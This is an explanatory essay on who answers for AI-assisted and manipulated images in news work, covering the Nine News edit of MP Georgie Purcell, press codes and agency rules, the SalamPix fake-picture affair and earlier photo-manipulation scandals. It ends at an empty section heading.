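# Who answers for an AI edit to an image in professional work

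## What happens when software edits a picture, and what it means to answer for it

Photo-editing programs can now generate parts of a picture: a person marks an area or enlarges the frame, and a model trained on other images fills the space with something that looks right. News organisations use these tools, and related software processes pictures in medicine, policing and property sales. Sometimes the result is false, and somebody has to explain the error, correct it and bear the consequences. People disagree about whether that should be the organisation that used the picture, the person who made or approved it, or the company that built the tool. The disagreement became very public in Australia in January 2024, over a graphic on the television news.

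### The Nine News picture

At the end of that month the Victorian state government in Australia decided to let duck hunting continue, although a parliamentary inquiry had recommended a ban. Georgie Purcell, a state MP for the Animal Justice Party, had worked for the ban. The Melbourne newsroom of the Nine television network illustrated the story with a graphic of Purcell and the state premier, Jacinta Allan. In the original photograph Purcell wears a dress. In Nine's graphic she wore a top and skirt that bared her midriff, and her breasts looked larger. Purcell posted the two versions on X and wrote that she could not imagine this happening to a male MP. *Graphic scenes*, a column on the Australian news site Crikey, reported that Purcell has tattoos on her stomach, so somebody could have checked the graphic and seen that the body was wrong.

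On Tuesday 30 January Hugh Nailon, who ran Nine's Melbourne news, apologised "unreservedly". He said the graphics department had found the photo online and resized it to fit the programme's format, which was common practice, and that during this process "automation by Photoshop created an image that was not consistent with the original". The network also said no staff member was behind the alteration, according to The New Daily's *Adobe casts doubt on Nine's photo-editing excuse*. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, replied the same day: "Any changes to this image would have required human intervention and approval."

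Many people took that reply as a refutation. PetaPixel's *News Station Blames Photoshop for ‘Sexist’ Edit of Female Politician* quotes David Ewing, a Photoshop tutor, who objected that Photoshop has no mind of its own and that somebody would have had to select the top and tell the program to shorten it. Purcell's party rejected what it called the "technical glitch excuse". Graphic designers contacted Purcell's office to say that, in their experience, this does not happen.

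Nine then told the ABC, the public broadcaster, that the midriff had appeared when someone dragged the image downwards with Photoshop's generative expand tool, which enlarges a picture's frame and generates what lies beyond the original edge. Waller (2024) relayed this part of the ABC's report on Adobe's user forum in *News Station Blames Photoshop for ‘Sexist’ Edit of Female Politician in Australia*. The Guardian's *Georgie Purcell photoshop scandal shows why transparency is crucial* (2024) reported that Nine also said it had worked from a copy that was already cropped. If Nine's account is right, the midriff could have appeared without anyone asking for a shorter top. The tool runs without any instruction about clothes, and Crikey got images of female politicians in revealing outfits when it left the instruction blank.

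The larger bust is harder to explain this way. As a reader pointed out in a comment under one of Crikey's reports, the tool generates new material only on the empty canvas and along the join. It could have changed Purcell's chest only if Nine's copy of the photo ended around there, which may well be what happened. A reply under *Were AI tools to blame in Nine photo error after all?* (2024), an article on the television trade site TV Tonight, at first left open how much of the photo Nine had put into the software. An update then linked to the picture Nine had apparently used and concluded that the software had filled "midriff and more".

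### How generative expand works

Adobe released generative expand in a test version of Photoshop in mid-2023. Adobe's *Feature summary* (2023) presents it as a way to enlarge the canvas, the area a picture occupies, with or without a text prompt. Capture's *Adobe launches new Generative Expand tool in Photoshop* reported that Adobe pitched it for pictures with a cut-off subject or the wrong proportions. A newsroom that needs a taller version of its picture of a politician is close to the intended customer.

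The table follows a picture from the web to the screen. The Photoshop steps come from Adobe's guides *Expand images with generative AI*, *Explore beyond the canvas with Generative Expand* and *How to quickly expand an image*. The first and last rows show what a newsroom does before and after those steps.

| Step | What a person does | What the software determines |
|---|---|---|
| Find a picture | Chooses the photo, and which copy of it to use | Nothing |
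| Enlarge the canvas | Drags the handles of the crop tool outward, leaving an empty area | Nothing |
| Give an instruction | Types a description (a prompt), or leaves the box empty | Nothing |
| Generate | Clicks a button | Everything visible in the new area, in every option |
| Choose | Picks one option, asks for more, or gives up | Which options there are to pick from |
| Save | Exports the picture as an ordinary image file and places it in the graphic | Nothing |
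| Approve and broadcast | Passes the finished graphic for use | Nothing |

A person acts in every row. Only one row describes an edit in which the software determines what the new part of the picture shows, but according to Nine, that kind of edit produced the bare midriff.

If an operator, the person who runs the tool, types "white dress", the result can be compared with that request. With an empty prompt box, Adobe explains, the tool fills the area based on the surrounding pixels. The operator has asked only for a taller picture, and every seam and hemline in the new part comes from the model. This is the purest form of a delegated edit, in which a person starts the process and software determines the content of the change. The bare midriff was also an unrequested change, one the software makes without being asked. A delegated edit doesn't have to include an unrequested change. If the tool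 had continued the dress, the operator would have delegated just as much, but nobody would have noticed.

Photoshop gave Crikey three options at each attempt in January 2024, and users who dislike the options can generate more. In its tutorial, Adobe titles this step "Pick your favorite" and tells users to select the option they like best. The steps are expanding, picking and exporting, and none includes comparing the result with a fuller photograph of the same scene. The human "approval" Adobe spoke of is therefore real, but choosing an image because it looks good is a weak check on whether it is accurate.

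How much the software has to make up depends on how the operator's starting copy is cropped. T.J. Thomson, who researches visual communication at RMIT University in Melbourne, showed this with the Purcell photo in *Nine was slammed for ‘AI editing’ a Victorian MP’s dress* (2024). When Thomson expanded a version that ended around Purcell's hips, Photoshop continued the dress. Thomson explained that the software has far more to supply when the copy stops at the neck or the middle of the torso, and the results vary more.

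When software extends a cropped photo of a person, a tighter crop leaves it more to generate and fewer clues about what belongs there. Suppose a graphic needs a picture 1,800 pixels high. A copy that reaches the hips might provide 1,400 of those rows, so the software generates 400, or 22 per cent of the result. A copy that stops at mid-chest might provide only 700, so the software generates 1,100, or 61 per cent. White fabric that runs unbroken from shoulder to hip is also hard to continue as anything except a dress, whereas white fabric at chest height could belong to a dress, a shirt or a crop top, all of which would blend well with the part above. The software then fills in the clothing using patterns the model learned from other people's pictures.

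### From colour correction to invented areas

Generative expand is an extreme case. Most software edits to professional pictures change far less, and it helps to order them by how much of the finished image still comes from what the camera recorded.

Colour correction is a mild edit. It shifts existing values by a setting applied to all or part of the picture. It can still mislead, by making a face look ill or a sky look threatening, but it adds no objects. Noise removal goes further, because the program estimates what each speckled pixel would have been without the speckle, and it can erase small true details along with the grain. Older sharpening tools raise the contrast along edges that the camera captured, while newer ones use a trained model to supply texture the camera never resolved, so a blurred number plate may come back with crisp but wrong characters. Object removal takes something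 out and then has to generate what was behind it. The most extreme edits generate areas with no photographic basis, like the lower half of Purcell's outfit.

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a technical specification for signed records of a file's editing history that travel with the file, lists standard names for actions such as adjusting colour, cropping, filtering, resizing and removing. In one of its examples, a newspaper's media desk opens a photojournalist's picture, crops it and adds a vignette (darkened corners), and each step is recorded. A separate field for the source of the content can distinguish human edits from the output of a trained model. Nailon's apology blurred this distinction by saying that the department had "resized" the image, a word most people understand as making the same picture larger or smaller. Nine's staff had changed the dimensions, and the software had added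 content to fill them.

Since 2024, more tools have appeared in the middle of the range. In November, Adobe (2026) announced new models for upscaling, noise removal and sharpening, which it says give "richer detail". It also announced a Photoshop function called Relight, which adds and adjusts light, and another called Generative Restyle, which turns typed instructions into adjustable sliders. The company expanded an AI agent that carries out edits in several steps across Adobe's programs, and previewed connections that let other companies' agents work directly in Photoshop files on the user's own computer. Such an agent could collect the brief from a shared document, make the edits and post the result to colleagues in a chat.

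Adobe says that professionals "remain in control throughout the process", since they decide when to delegate and can step in at any moment. That is true, but they may not step in. By Nine's own account, somebody there dragged the handle, and the tool required somebody to choose the option. An operator who hands a whole job to an agent may do neither, and the only steps certain to involve a person could be the opening instruction and, if anyone looks, the final approval.

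### The people and companies involved

Several parties stand between a photograph and the public. The picture supplier is the photographer, agency or website that the image comes from; Nine took its copy from the web. The toolmaker, which the EU's AI Act calls the "provider", builds and supplies the software, here Adobe. The deployer is the organisation that uses the tool in its own work, here Nine. Within the deployer are the operator and the approver, who passes the finished picture for use.

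The operator and the approver may be the same person, or there may be hardly any approval at all. A graphics worker at a major Australian news network told Crikey that colleagues used Photoshop's AI features many times a day, under tight deadlines, and had expected something like the Purcell picture sooner or later. "Honestly there is not a lot of people checking our work," the worker said. This is one anonymous account, and the worker's employer may not be Nine, but it is a reason not to assume that several editors checked the graphic. Nine has not publicly named an operator or an approver. The person in the picture took no part in any of this and is owed an answer.

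### Cause, fault and answerability

Much of the argument about the Purcell picture made no progress because people meant different things by "Who is responsible?" Some were asking who caused the error, others who was at fault, and others who was answerable for it.

Several acts and events caused the false picture. Somebody had cropped the photo, and somebody at Nine extended the cropped copy instead of looking for a fuller one. The model generated a bare midriff, the operator kept that option, and whoever looked at the picture last let it through. If any one of these had not happened, the picture would probably not have gone to air, so there is little point in looking for a single cause.

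To be at fault, a person must also have fallen short of a standard that applied to them. The Australian journalists' code, which Thomson cites, requires journalists to present pictures that are true and accurate and to disclose manipulation that is likely to mislead. Nine's graphic failed on both counts. It is much harder to say whether a particular employee was at fault, because that depends on what the person knew about the tool, how much time they had, and whether checking was part of their job. Purcell suspected that staff weren't paying attention, and told Crikey that Nine would have picked up on it if the graphic had put Jacinta Allan in a crop top. If she is right, the failure was that staff saw nothing unusual in the graphic, and how the pixels were made hardly matters to that failure. Whoever first cropped the photo contributed to the error but did nothing wrong.

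Being answerable for an outcome means having to explain it, put it right and accept the consequences, whether or not one caused it. An employer can be answerable for an employee's work without blaming the employee. The law covers only part of this obligation. Thomson thought a defamation case possible if the altered image had caused or could cause "serious harm". Rita Matulionyte, a law lecturer at Macquarie University, told the Guardian she doubted that copyright rules against derogatory alteration of a work would help Purcell, who had not taken the photo. Purcell received an explanation and an apology.

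Nine and Adobe were answering separate questions, so their statements don't contradict each other. Nine said that a Photoshop function generated the false content, and Adobe said that such a picture could not come about without people. Crikey made this argument at the time, comparing Photoshop to a faulty machine on a production line, which introduces the flaw while the manufacturer remains to blame for the product. Somebody ran the tool and somebody kept the result, so Nine's claim that no staff member was behind the alteration is wrong unless it meant only that nobody set out to change Purcell's clothes.

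Nine's explanation could be called an automation excuse, a public account that names the software as the source of an error. Such an excuse can be accurate about the cause without settling who answers for the error. Purcell seems to have seen it this way. In an interview reported in The Nightly's *Channel Nine's 'sexist' AI image of MP Georgie Purcell*, she accepted Nine's apology and said she was satisfied with how the network had otherwise handled the matter, but added, "I'm not sure I buy the AI excuse."

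There are three main positions on who answers for an AI edit. The first is that the organisation that publishes or uses the picture answers for it, whatever tool its staff used, because it chose to show people the picture. The second is that the operator or approver must answer personally, because a named person had the chance to stop the error and a duty to check for it. The third is that the toolmaker shares responsibility, because it designed the function, trained the model and knows better than any customer how both can go wrong.

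## The case that the publisher answers, whatever tool was used

The plainest version of this position comes from British press regulation. IPSO, the regulator that most of Britain's large newspaper groups have joined, judges complaints against the Editors' Code of Practice. Elizabeth Steigenberger, IPSO's standards policy officer, writes in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that the code applies to everything a member publishes, whatever tools the staff used, and that responsibility "always rests with the publisher". Steigenberger concedes that AI material can be hard to spot, but doesn't ask less of publishers because of it.

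The code's accuracy clause gives editors two duties. They must take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading information, and they must correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. A publisher that took every reasonable care has met the first duty but must still correct the error, so it can be answerable without being at fault. IPSO does not regulate Australian television, but if Nine had been a British newspaper, its account of how generative expand produced the midriff would have mattered to whether it had taken care, but not to whether it had to correct the picture.

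### Publishers, newsrooms or journalists

Other press bodies agree that the tool is no excuse, but they don't all hold the same party responsible. A heading in *Jahresbericht 2024*, the annual report of the German press council (Deutscher Presserat), translates as "Artificial intelligence: responsibility lies with the newsrooms".

The US Society of Professional Journalists revised its code of ethics in 2026 for the first time in twelve years. According to CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), the draft that a committee released in August made journalists responsible for their work "regardless of the tools and technology used" and warned that speed and technology don't excuse inaccuracy. The committee left out the term "AI" so that the text wouldn't date too quickly, and it didn't ban the software because some journalists have to use it at work. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who directs a computational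 journalism lab at Northwestern University and advised the committee, thought some journalists might accept having AI write an article from material they had gathered themselves, as long as they took responsibility for the result.

The society's board endorsed the revisions on 25 September, and 93 per cent of the members who voted approved them. The society announced the result at its convention in Columbus, Ohio, according to its press release in Editor and Publisher, *SPJ overwhelmingly approves revisions to its Code of Ethics*. The revisions cover AI and machine-generated content. They remain voluntary guidance, and the code is not a set of enforceable rules, according to SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026).

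IPSO regulates publishers, while the SPJ consists of individual journalists, so each body addresses its own members. The difference in their wording doesn't show that Britain blames companies and America blames individuals. The wording hardly matters for a freelancer who edits and posts a picture alone, but it does at a television network, because a code for individuals can't oblige the company to hire a second person to check the graphics desk's work.

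### What the agencies allow

News agencies, which sell text and pictures to other media, have more specific rules about images. dpa (2026), the German Press Agency, issued its current AI guidelines and staff directive in June 2026. Impress (2025), a second, smaller British press regulator, published a note on good practice with AI. In 2024, The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, quoted the rules of the Associated Press (AP), Agence France-Presse (AFP) and the picture agency Getty.

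| Organisation | What it rules out | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| dpa | News photos and videos that anyone has generated or manipulated with AI | AI images that are themselves the story, with a disclaimer |
| AP | AI images that it suspects or knows to be false depictions of reality | AI illustrations that are the subject of a story, with a clear label in the caption |
| AFP | Photos and videos that someone has staged, manipulated or edited so that they mislead about events | Editing that leaves no false picture of events |
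| Getty | "Extreme" changes to colour or light | Small colour adjustments, and removal of red eye or of dust from a dirty lens |
| Impress | Photorealistic AI images of real people or events | Generic AI images with a clear and prominent label |

AFP's wording concerns the result of an edit, while dpa's concerns how the edit was made. If generative expand had continued Purcell's dress correctly, an AFP editor could argue that the picture misled nobody, but dpa's rule would still exclude it because software had made up part of a news photograph. The dpa rule is stricter but easier to follow on a deadline, because an operator only needs to know which functions generate new content, not what the politician was really wearing.

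dpa's published directive leaves open whether noise removal and sharpening count as manipulation when they rely on trained models, as they now often do. However, dpa also has a practical guide for staff with further binding instructions. The agency uses Firefly, Adobe's image generator, for graphics. A newsroom with one rule for photos and another for graphics has to decide which one covers a photograph inside a graphic, like Nine's picture, and tell the graphics desk.

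According to dpa, AI has a supporting role, a human makes the final decision on using what it produces, and AI tools are not fit to verify facts conclusively. The regulator Impress has a binding Standards Code that requires human review of every use of AI that leads to publication. Impress's note isn't binding, but the regulator says a publisher that can show it thought carefully about the note's examples may be better able to defend itself against a complaint.

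### When a label comes too late

Two press councils have dealt with publishers that made changes after publication. In March 2025 a member of the public complained to France's Council for Journalistic Ethics and Mediation (CDJM), a self-regulatory body, about an article on the video games site Jeuxvideo.com. The article reported a survey that found young people unpunctual, and joked that this would have driven Steve Jobs mad. It included an AI-generated image of the late Apple co-founder, his face contorted by anger. The editors added the notice "Image generated by AI" after the council wrote to them on 4 March.

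Blocman (2025) reports in *First opinion of the Council for Journalistic Ethics and Mediation* that the council, in an opinion adopted on 8 July 2025, found that Jeuxvideo.com had breached the duty of accuracy despite the notice. It rejected the complaint about dignity because showing someone angry, even after their death, isn't in itself degrading. The council objected to more than the timing. It held that a caption or credit identifying an image as artificial isn't enough, because many readers may never notice it, and that editors should prefer the work of photojournalists to realistic images that could mislead or confuse.

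This is a demanding standard. Few readers can have believed that Jobs, who died in 2011, had reacted to a survey published in 2025, so this image did little harm. The council was protecting readers' general ability to trust that a realistic picture in the press is a photograph, and an editor might reasonably think a caption does that well enough. Labels, which EU law also requires for some AI images, would be of little use if nobody read them, but the council cited no measurement of how many people do. Still, it found against the site, and it did not need to establish who had typed the prompt or which company's model had generated the face.

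The German press council reached a similar result in a case about a text. In March 2026 it reprimanded the German edition of Business Insider for a first-person account of working from home with a small child, which was published under a woman's name but written by an AI (Deutscher Presserat, *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung*, 2026). The newsroom later deleted the piece, but the council still found a serious breach of the duty of care. In both cases, the publisher's steps to repair the error did not cancel the breach.

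### Why the publisher is a sensible choice

The codes give little argument for their rule, but one isn't hard to reconstruct. It starts with the publisher's control over which software its staff may use, and for what. dpa's directive encourages staff to use AI for tasks such as turning a report that a journalist has written and checked into a summary or an audio script, but keeps it out of news photographs. Nine could have left Photoshop on every computer and forbidden staff to use generative expand on pictures of real people. An individual operator can't make that rule for a whole desk. Adobe can't make it either, because people use the same function for things other than news, such as birthday cards.

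The publisher also decides how many staff work a shift, how long they have for each graphic, and whether a second person checks the result. The graphics worker who told Crikey that few people checked the work was describing conditions that employees can complain about but rarely change. If management makes errors more likely by cutting the time for checking, it would be odd for it to blame the person who ran out of time.

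Nine could have looked for a fuller photograph before the broadcast, and only Nine could broadcast an apology to the same viewers afterwards. Those viewers had relied on Nine's news bulletin, and most had no idea that Photoshop was involved, let alone which function. Purcell knew whom to complain to without learning how the software worked.

Much of this position's force is practical. Nine and Adobe gave different accounts of the picture, and nobody outside the network could check what had happened on the operator's screen. If Nine had not had to answer until the cause was clear, Purcell might still be waiting for an answer. A publisher that answers whatever the cause can apologise on the first day and argue with its software supplier later.

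All of this assumes that the publisher's own staff handled the edit. News outlets also buy pictures that other people have made, altered and sold on, and they have much less control over those pictures.

### The SalamPix pictures

A news photograph often passes through several businesses. A photographer sends it to an agency, a second agency resells it in another country, and a news outlet licenses it there. Paul Melcher, a former executive at the picture agencies Corbis and Gamma Press, writes in his Kaptur essay *A question of trust* that the Dutch national agency, ANP, handles around 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies and can't examine each one. Agencies therefore vet a source once and afterwards treat whatever it sends as verified.

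In late February and March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, German media published pictures from Iran. One showed an Iranian aircraft carrier from above, another an explosion in a Tehran street, and a third the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with his son Mojtaba. They came from an Iranian agency, SalamPix, which had supplied them to Abaca Press, an established French agency. Abaca had distributed them to the databases of other agencies, including dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago in Germany. Der Spiegel, the German news magazine, got its SalamPix pictures from those three, and the Dutch broadcaster RTL got SalamPix pictures through ANP.

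News agencies raised the first doubts. After a tip from Belga, the Belgian agency, ANP examined the files' metadata, ran forensic checks and found several signs that pictures weren't authentic. Early in March it blocked the supplier and removed about 1,000 Iran-related photos from its database. ANP suspected only some of them, so it probably removed genuine pictures too. Reuters had made the same trade-off in 2006, when it withdrew all 920 pictures by a photographer who had edited an image of Beirut to thicken the smoke.

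ANP also warned RTL. Two days after Dutch media reported the removal, RTL disclosed that its news service had used three of the pictures on its website and in its app. It took them down and explained publicly which images it had removed and why, according to Baig and Kietzmann (2026) in *Fact check*, an article by the German international broadcaster DW.

Der Spiegel asked Neuramancer, a German forensics company, to analyse five suspicious pictures. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* reports that the company classified three as probably AI-generated: the aircraft carrier, the Khamenei portrait and a picture of an embassy building in Niger. It found traces of Flux 2, an AI image tool, in the picture of the Tehran explosion, and no sign of AI in the fifth picture, of Iranian schoolgirls. Der Spiegel also removed several images, called AI-generated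 pictures in news reporting a clear taboo and promised to review the case internally. It reported that many other outlets were affected, including Die Zeit, the Süddeutsche Zeitung and the public broadcaster WDR.

Further up the supply chain, an Iranian photographer admitted feeding pictures from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards into the agency system without marking their source. Abaca's chief executive, Jean-Michel Psaila, acknowledged that SalamPix had been sloppy. The three German agencies blocked SalamPix. Many agencies sent clients kill notices, which are instructions to withdraw a picture from publication.

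DW then searched its own output and also found SalamPix pictures. It removed them all and put a correction under each article it had changed. Its editor-in-chief, Mathias Stamm, said, "If we make a mistake, we acknowledge it and remain transparent." Baig and Kietzmann found deformed fingers and misaligned windows in a picture that supposedly showed a protest in Mahabad in November 2022, so the problems with this supplier may have begun more than three years before anyone blocked it.

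None of these outlets had run the tool that made the pictures or had any influence over how SalamPix worked. They had chosen their suppliers, but the argument from control is still much weaker here than it was with Nine. The volume of pictures, however, is a weaker excuse than it seems. DW receives some 140,000 agency images a day but publishes a small fraction of them, and a desk that can't inspect every image it receives can still look closely at the ones it chooses. When DW's staff zoomed in on a Tehran street scene, they found gibberish written on a wall and a car, although they were looking for faults by then, which makes faults easier to find.

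The other half of the argument still holds. Readers had seen the pictures in Der Spiegel and on DW's site, and had probably never heard of SalamPix or Abaca. Only the outlets could take the pictures off their pages and explain what had happened. They did both without claiming that the duty belonged to someone further up the supply chain.

### What agency privilege excuses

Under German law, agency privilege (*Agenturprivileg*) generally lets media rely on material from recognised news agencies without checking it again. The rule isn't in any statute. As Kaptur explains, German courts developed it over about fifty years, and the Federal Constitutional Court affirmed it. The courts reasoned that the press couldn't report fully and quickly if each outlet had to verify every item.

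The privilege shields a publisher from liability for false agency material as long as the publisher has taken ordinary journalistic care. The privilege ends when the publisher has concrete reasons to doubt the material. After a correction or kill notice, the publisher has to remove the item quickly. The duty of care never disappears, and it grows with the damage a false report could do to someone's reputation. A picture of a named person committing a crime therefore needs more checking than a picture of an empty street, even if the same agency sent both.

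The privilege gave German outlets a decent defence for first publishing the SalamPix pictures, but it would not have protected an outlet that left them up after a kill notice. Once the Dutch press had reported that ANP was removing about 1,000 SalamPix photos, any editor who read the report had a concrete reason to search the archive for that name, even if no kill notice had arrived. A search could find the name in credits such as Der Spiegel's for the aircraft carrier picture, which listed SalamPix, Abaca Press and Picture Alliance.

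The privilege mostly concerns fault and legal liability. It doesn't require a newspaper to stay silent about an error that wasn't its fault, and the German outlets didn't interpret it that way. RTL in the Netherlands, where the German rule doesn't apply, responded much as DW did.

The privilege makes sense only if the agency has done the checking that the publisher skips, and dpa's published rules show that its checks vary by source. dpa reviews all photos and videos from its regular suppliers, and its contracts forbid them to generate or manipulate news pictures with AI. For international partners, it relies on choosing agencies with the same standards, such as AP. It checks individual purchases and pictures from some international photo agencies "when warranted". It also keeps a blacklist of suspicious sources and authors, which it updates with G39, a group of photo agencies.

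Contracts and newsroom review cover the people closest to dpa. Pictures from further away may go unchecked unless something has already raised suspicion, and a blacklist only stops sources that somebody has already caught. dpa doesn't say which category Abaca's pictures fell into, but pictures that one foreign agency resells from another seem likely to get the lighter checks. The publisher trusted dpa Picture Alliance, which trusted Abaca, which trusted SalamPix. A legal rule that excuses the publisher from checking is hard to justify if its supplier was also relying on someone else.

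### Should the suppliers share the burden?

After the affair, some German magazines reportedly began asking agencies to sign letters accepting full liability for any fake that got through. Melcher objects that this reverses agency privilege, because publishers already have legal protection when they rely on an agency and now want the agency to insure them as well. Melcher would rather keep responsibility spread along the chain, because if one party carries all the liability, the others can stop checking. The BVPA, the association of German picture suppliers, also favours a joint approach, and the subtitle of its position paper of 24 June, *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern* (2026), calls on everyone involved to take responsibility together.

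Picture suppliers have an obvious interest in this view, but that doesn't make it wrong. Melcher supports it with a 2026 survey of 534 people in the industry by Lars Bauernschmitt, a professor in Hanover who used to chair the picture suppliers' association. It found that 23.6 per cent of media outlets had published AI-generated content unintentionally, up from 18.6 per cent a year earlier, and more than half planned to use AI-generated images or video deliberately. AI images made up 0.015 per cent of the combined catalogues of the twelve German agencies that disclosed their holdings. Melcher concludes that the liability letters make the cleanest part of the chain answer for the publishers' problem.

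The figures don't support that conclusion. An agency can count only the AI images it knows about, and before March 2026 SalamPix's pictures would have counted as photographs. The share of outlets that published AI content by accident doesn't show where they got it, and some may have got it from agencies. Melcher also estimates, without a source, that the chain works for about 99.9 per cent of images. If the remaining 0.1 per cent were all fakes, ANP alone would be passing on 60 a day.

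The SalamPix affair is also a problem for the claim that shared responsibility gives everyone a reason to check. Responsibility was shared, and each business relied on the one before it instead of checking. Melcher acknowledges this, but replies that the same network found the fakes and withdrew them. It did, and Belga and ANP deserve credit for that, but they found the fakes after publication. Their discovery supports the use of warning systems, but it doesn't show that the checks meant to happen before publication worked.

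A publisher can answer to its readers and still have a claim against its supplier. If Der Spiegel corrects its pages, explains the error and then recovers its costs from an agency that broke a contract, both have met their responsibilities. A liability letter that only settles who pays is an ordinary commercial term, though a small agency may be unable to refuse it. The letter becomes objectionable when the publisher uses it as a substitute for the correction or as a reason to stop checking pictures.

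### A royal photograph withdrawn

In March 2024, several picture agencies distributed a family photograph of the Princess of Wales and her children, issued by Kensington Palace, then withdrew it because of retouching. Agencies do this with a "kill order", which stops distribution at once, according to The Conversation. The withdrawal meant that someone had edited the photo more than the agencies' rules allow, not that it was fake or AI-generated.

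Melcher notes that the chain sometimes starts with an institution or government press office instead of a photographer, and a palace is one such source. No one doubted that the picture came from the palace, which made it easy to treat as sound, but knowing who sent a photograph doesn't establish what they did to it. Something similar happened in 2008, when the Revolutionary Guards released a picture of a missile launch with an extra rocket added to hide a misfire. AFP distributed it, and it reached front pages around the world before The New York Times exposed the edit within a day.

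The rules in the royal case were right, and the agencies enforced them against a very prominent source. But a kill order can only stop a picture from spreading further. Anyone who had already seen the photograph would learn about the editing only if the outlet that showed it to them said so, and the agencies couldn't do that for their customers.

### When the organisation apologises and nobody answers

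Nine's apology illustrates a serious objection to holding the publisher responsible. The network named neither an operator nor an approver, and it accepted responsibility for something that, by its own account, no one there had done. Viewers had no way of knowing whether Nine had changed how it checks graphics, or whether the same desk was using the same function the next evening. An apology like this can shield everyone inside the company, the operator because the company has apologised and the manager because an operator ran the tool.

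A defender of the publisher's responsibility can reply that this was only part of an answer. Being answerable includes explaining the outcome, and "automation by Photoshop" explains how the image was altered but not why nobody stopped it from being published. RTL gave a fuller account, identifying the pictures and the reasons for removing them, though its error was also less embarrassing. To explain the outcome completely, an organisation has to find out who on its staff did what.

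For controversial content, or content that could reveal sensitive information about an identifiable person, Impress suggests a written note made at the time, with the date, the tool, the prompt and the name of whoever approved the result. If Nine had kept such a note, it could have said whether the prompt box was empty and whether anyone had compared the graphic with another photo, without publicly naming anyone. If it had named a graphics worker, the public would probably have blamed that person for decisions about staffing and software that somebody else had made.

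The reply is partly convincing, but it relies on work that outsiders can't see. Der Spiegel promised an internal review, and readers have to trust that it took place and led to something. Press councils offer limited help. The French and German decisions dealt with what was published, and neither ordered the newsroom to change its practices. The SPJ's code is voluntary, and Impress can't enforce its advice on keeping records. A publisher can therefore satisfy outsiders without changing its procedures.

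dpa's directive at least makes it harder for responsibility to vanish inside the agency. Every AI-assisted version of a report needs a journalist to review it and verify the facts before publication. When an error gets through, there is a particular person to ask, and that person may have had thirty seconds or an hour to look.

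## The case that the person who made or approved the edit answers

Picture editors had to decide who answers for an altered image long before AI could generate parts of one. When they found that a photographer had altered a news picture, they usually stopped working with the photographer, published a correction and kept the rest of the picture desk in their jobs. Four scandals between 2003 and 2016 show what happened to the people who altered pictures and to those who approved them.

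### Four altered photographs

On 31 March 2003, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page picture by Brian Walski, who was covering the invasion of Iraq for the paper. It showed a British soldier directing Iraqi civilians to take cover near Basra. Several civilians in the background appeared twice because Walski had combined two photographs taken moments apart. He did it to improve the composition, according to the paper's *Editor's Note*.

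Colin Crawford, the paper's director of photography, at first hoped for an equipment fault and said aloud that there had to be a "satellite glitch explanation", according to Poynter (2003), an American journalism institute. Walski gave no such explanation. He apologised to the whole photography staff in an email that mentioned a long, hot and stressful day but added, "I offer no excuses here." A colleague who met him soon afterwards said Walski had not slept for 36 hours. The paper dismissed him on 1 April.

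Editors had also approved the picture. Thom McGuire, who ran photography at the Hartford Courant, a sister paper, looked through about 500 pictures that Sunday night. He liked Walski's so much that he called Los Angeles for more caption information and ran it across six columns of his front page. "I missed the manipulation," he said. A Courant employee noticed the repeated figures while looking through images for a friend. Poynter mentioned no penalty for McGuire or for whoever chose the picture in Los Angeles.

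Reuters withdrew Adnan Hajj's 920 pictures after the Lebanese freelance photographer thickened the smoke in a picture of Beirut. Bloggers noticed the smoke in August 2006, during the war between Israel and Hezbollah, and then found a second picture in which an Israeli jet dropped three flares instead of the one in the original. Hajj said he had been trying to remove dust marks and had made mistakes because of bad working conditions, according to The Irish Times' *Journalist fired for altering photos*. He had used the clone tool, which copies one part of a picture over another, on a laptop in the dark. He denied altering the jet picture. Reuters' chief executive later said an internal investigation had found the manipulation deliberate, with an "aesthetic, not political" motive, according to EPUK's *Reuters reveal fallout of Hajj controversy* (2007).

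Garry Hershorn, a Reuters photo editor, told NPR that the smoke picture had "slipped through the system". A photo editor had looked at it, coded it and sent it to clients. The copying was crude enough that the Telegraph's picture editor said an amateur could have done better, so a careful approver should have caught it. Reuters had also loosened the system during the war to save time, letting photographers send pictures straight to its global desk instead of through Beirut.

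Reuters stopped working with Hajj and dismissed one of his superiors, whom it did not name. Snoddy (2007), in *How to save the face of a venerable news organisation*, calls this person the Middle East chief photographer, while EPUK says Middle East picture editor. If Hajj's pictures went directly to the global desk, the dismissed superior may not have been the editor who approved the smoke picture. Reuters also rewrote its rules, changing the working conditions Hajj had blamed. Photographers could do only minor Photoshop work in the field, and picture desks with calibrated screens would remove dust. A senior member of the desk had to approve any potentially controversial picture.

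In September 2013 Narciso Contreras, a freelancer for AP, photographed a Syrian rebel fighter ducking for cover. A colleague's video camera lay on the ground in one corner of the picture. Contreras thought it might distract viewers, so he cloned background over it before he sent the picture to the AP photo desk. Early in 2014 he told his editors about the edit himself. They checked all 494 of his pictures that the agency had distributed, against the original files where possible, and found no other alteration. AP cut ties with him and removed all his images from its public archive, although he had shared in a Pulitzer Prize for the agency's Syrian coverage the year before. Contreras said he was ashamed and had "to assume the consequences". AP named no editor who had handled the picture. There may have been little for an editor to notice, since the camera had no news value and the copying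 was good.

Steve McCurry, known for the National Geographic cover portrait *Afghan Girl*, had no employer to dismiss him. In 2016 a visitor to his exhibition in Italy noticed part of a traffic sign sticking out of a passer-by's leg in a street scene from Cuba. McCurry said his studio often printed and shipped pictures while he was travelling. He called the picture "a mistake for which I have to take responsibility", as PetaPixel's *Botched Steve McCurry Print Leads to Photoshop Scandal* (2016) reported. But he also told Italian interviewers that he would never have authorised the change, and that the lab technician who made it no longer worked with him.

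Other people then found more McCurry pictures that existed in two versions. A player was missing from one version of a scene in Bangladesh, and two people, two carts and a light pole were missing from one version of another picture. McCurry had accounted only for the Cuban picture, and a single careless technician is a poor explanation for several. The technician is the only person known to have lost work over the scandal. When a reporter from the Spanish newspaper El País asked McCurry about it nine years later, he said "This is old news, man" and left the interview, according to PetaPixel's *Steve McCurry Abruptly Ends Interview Over Old Photoshop Scandal* (2025).

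### What the photographers' code requires

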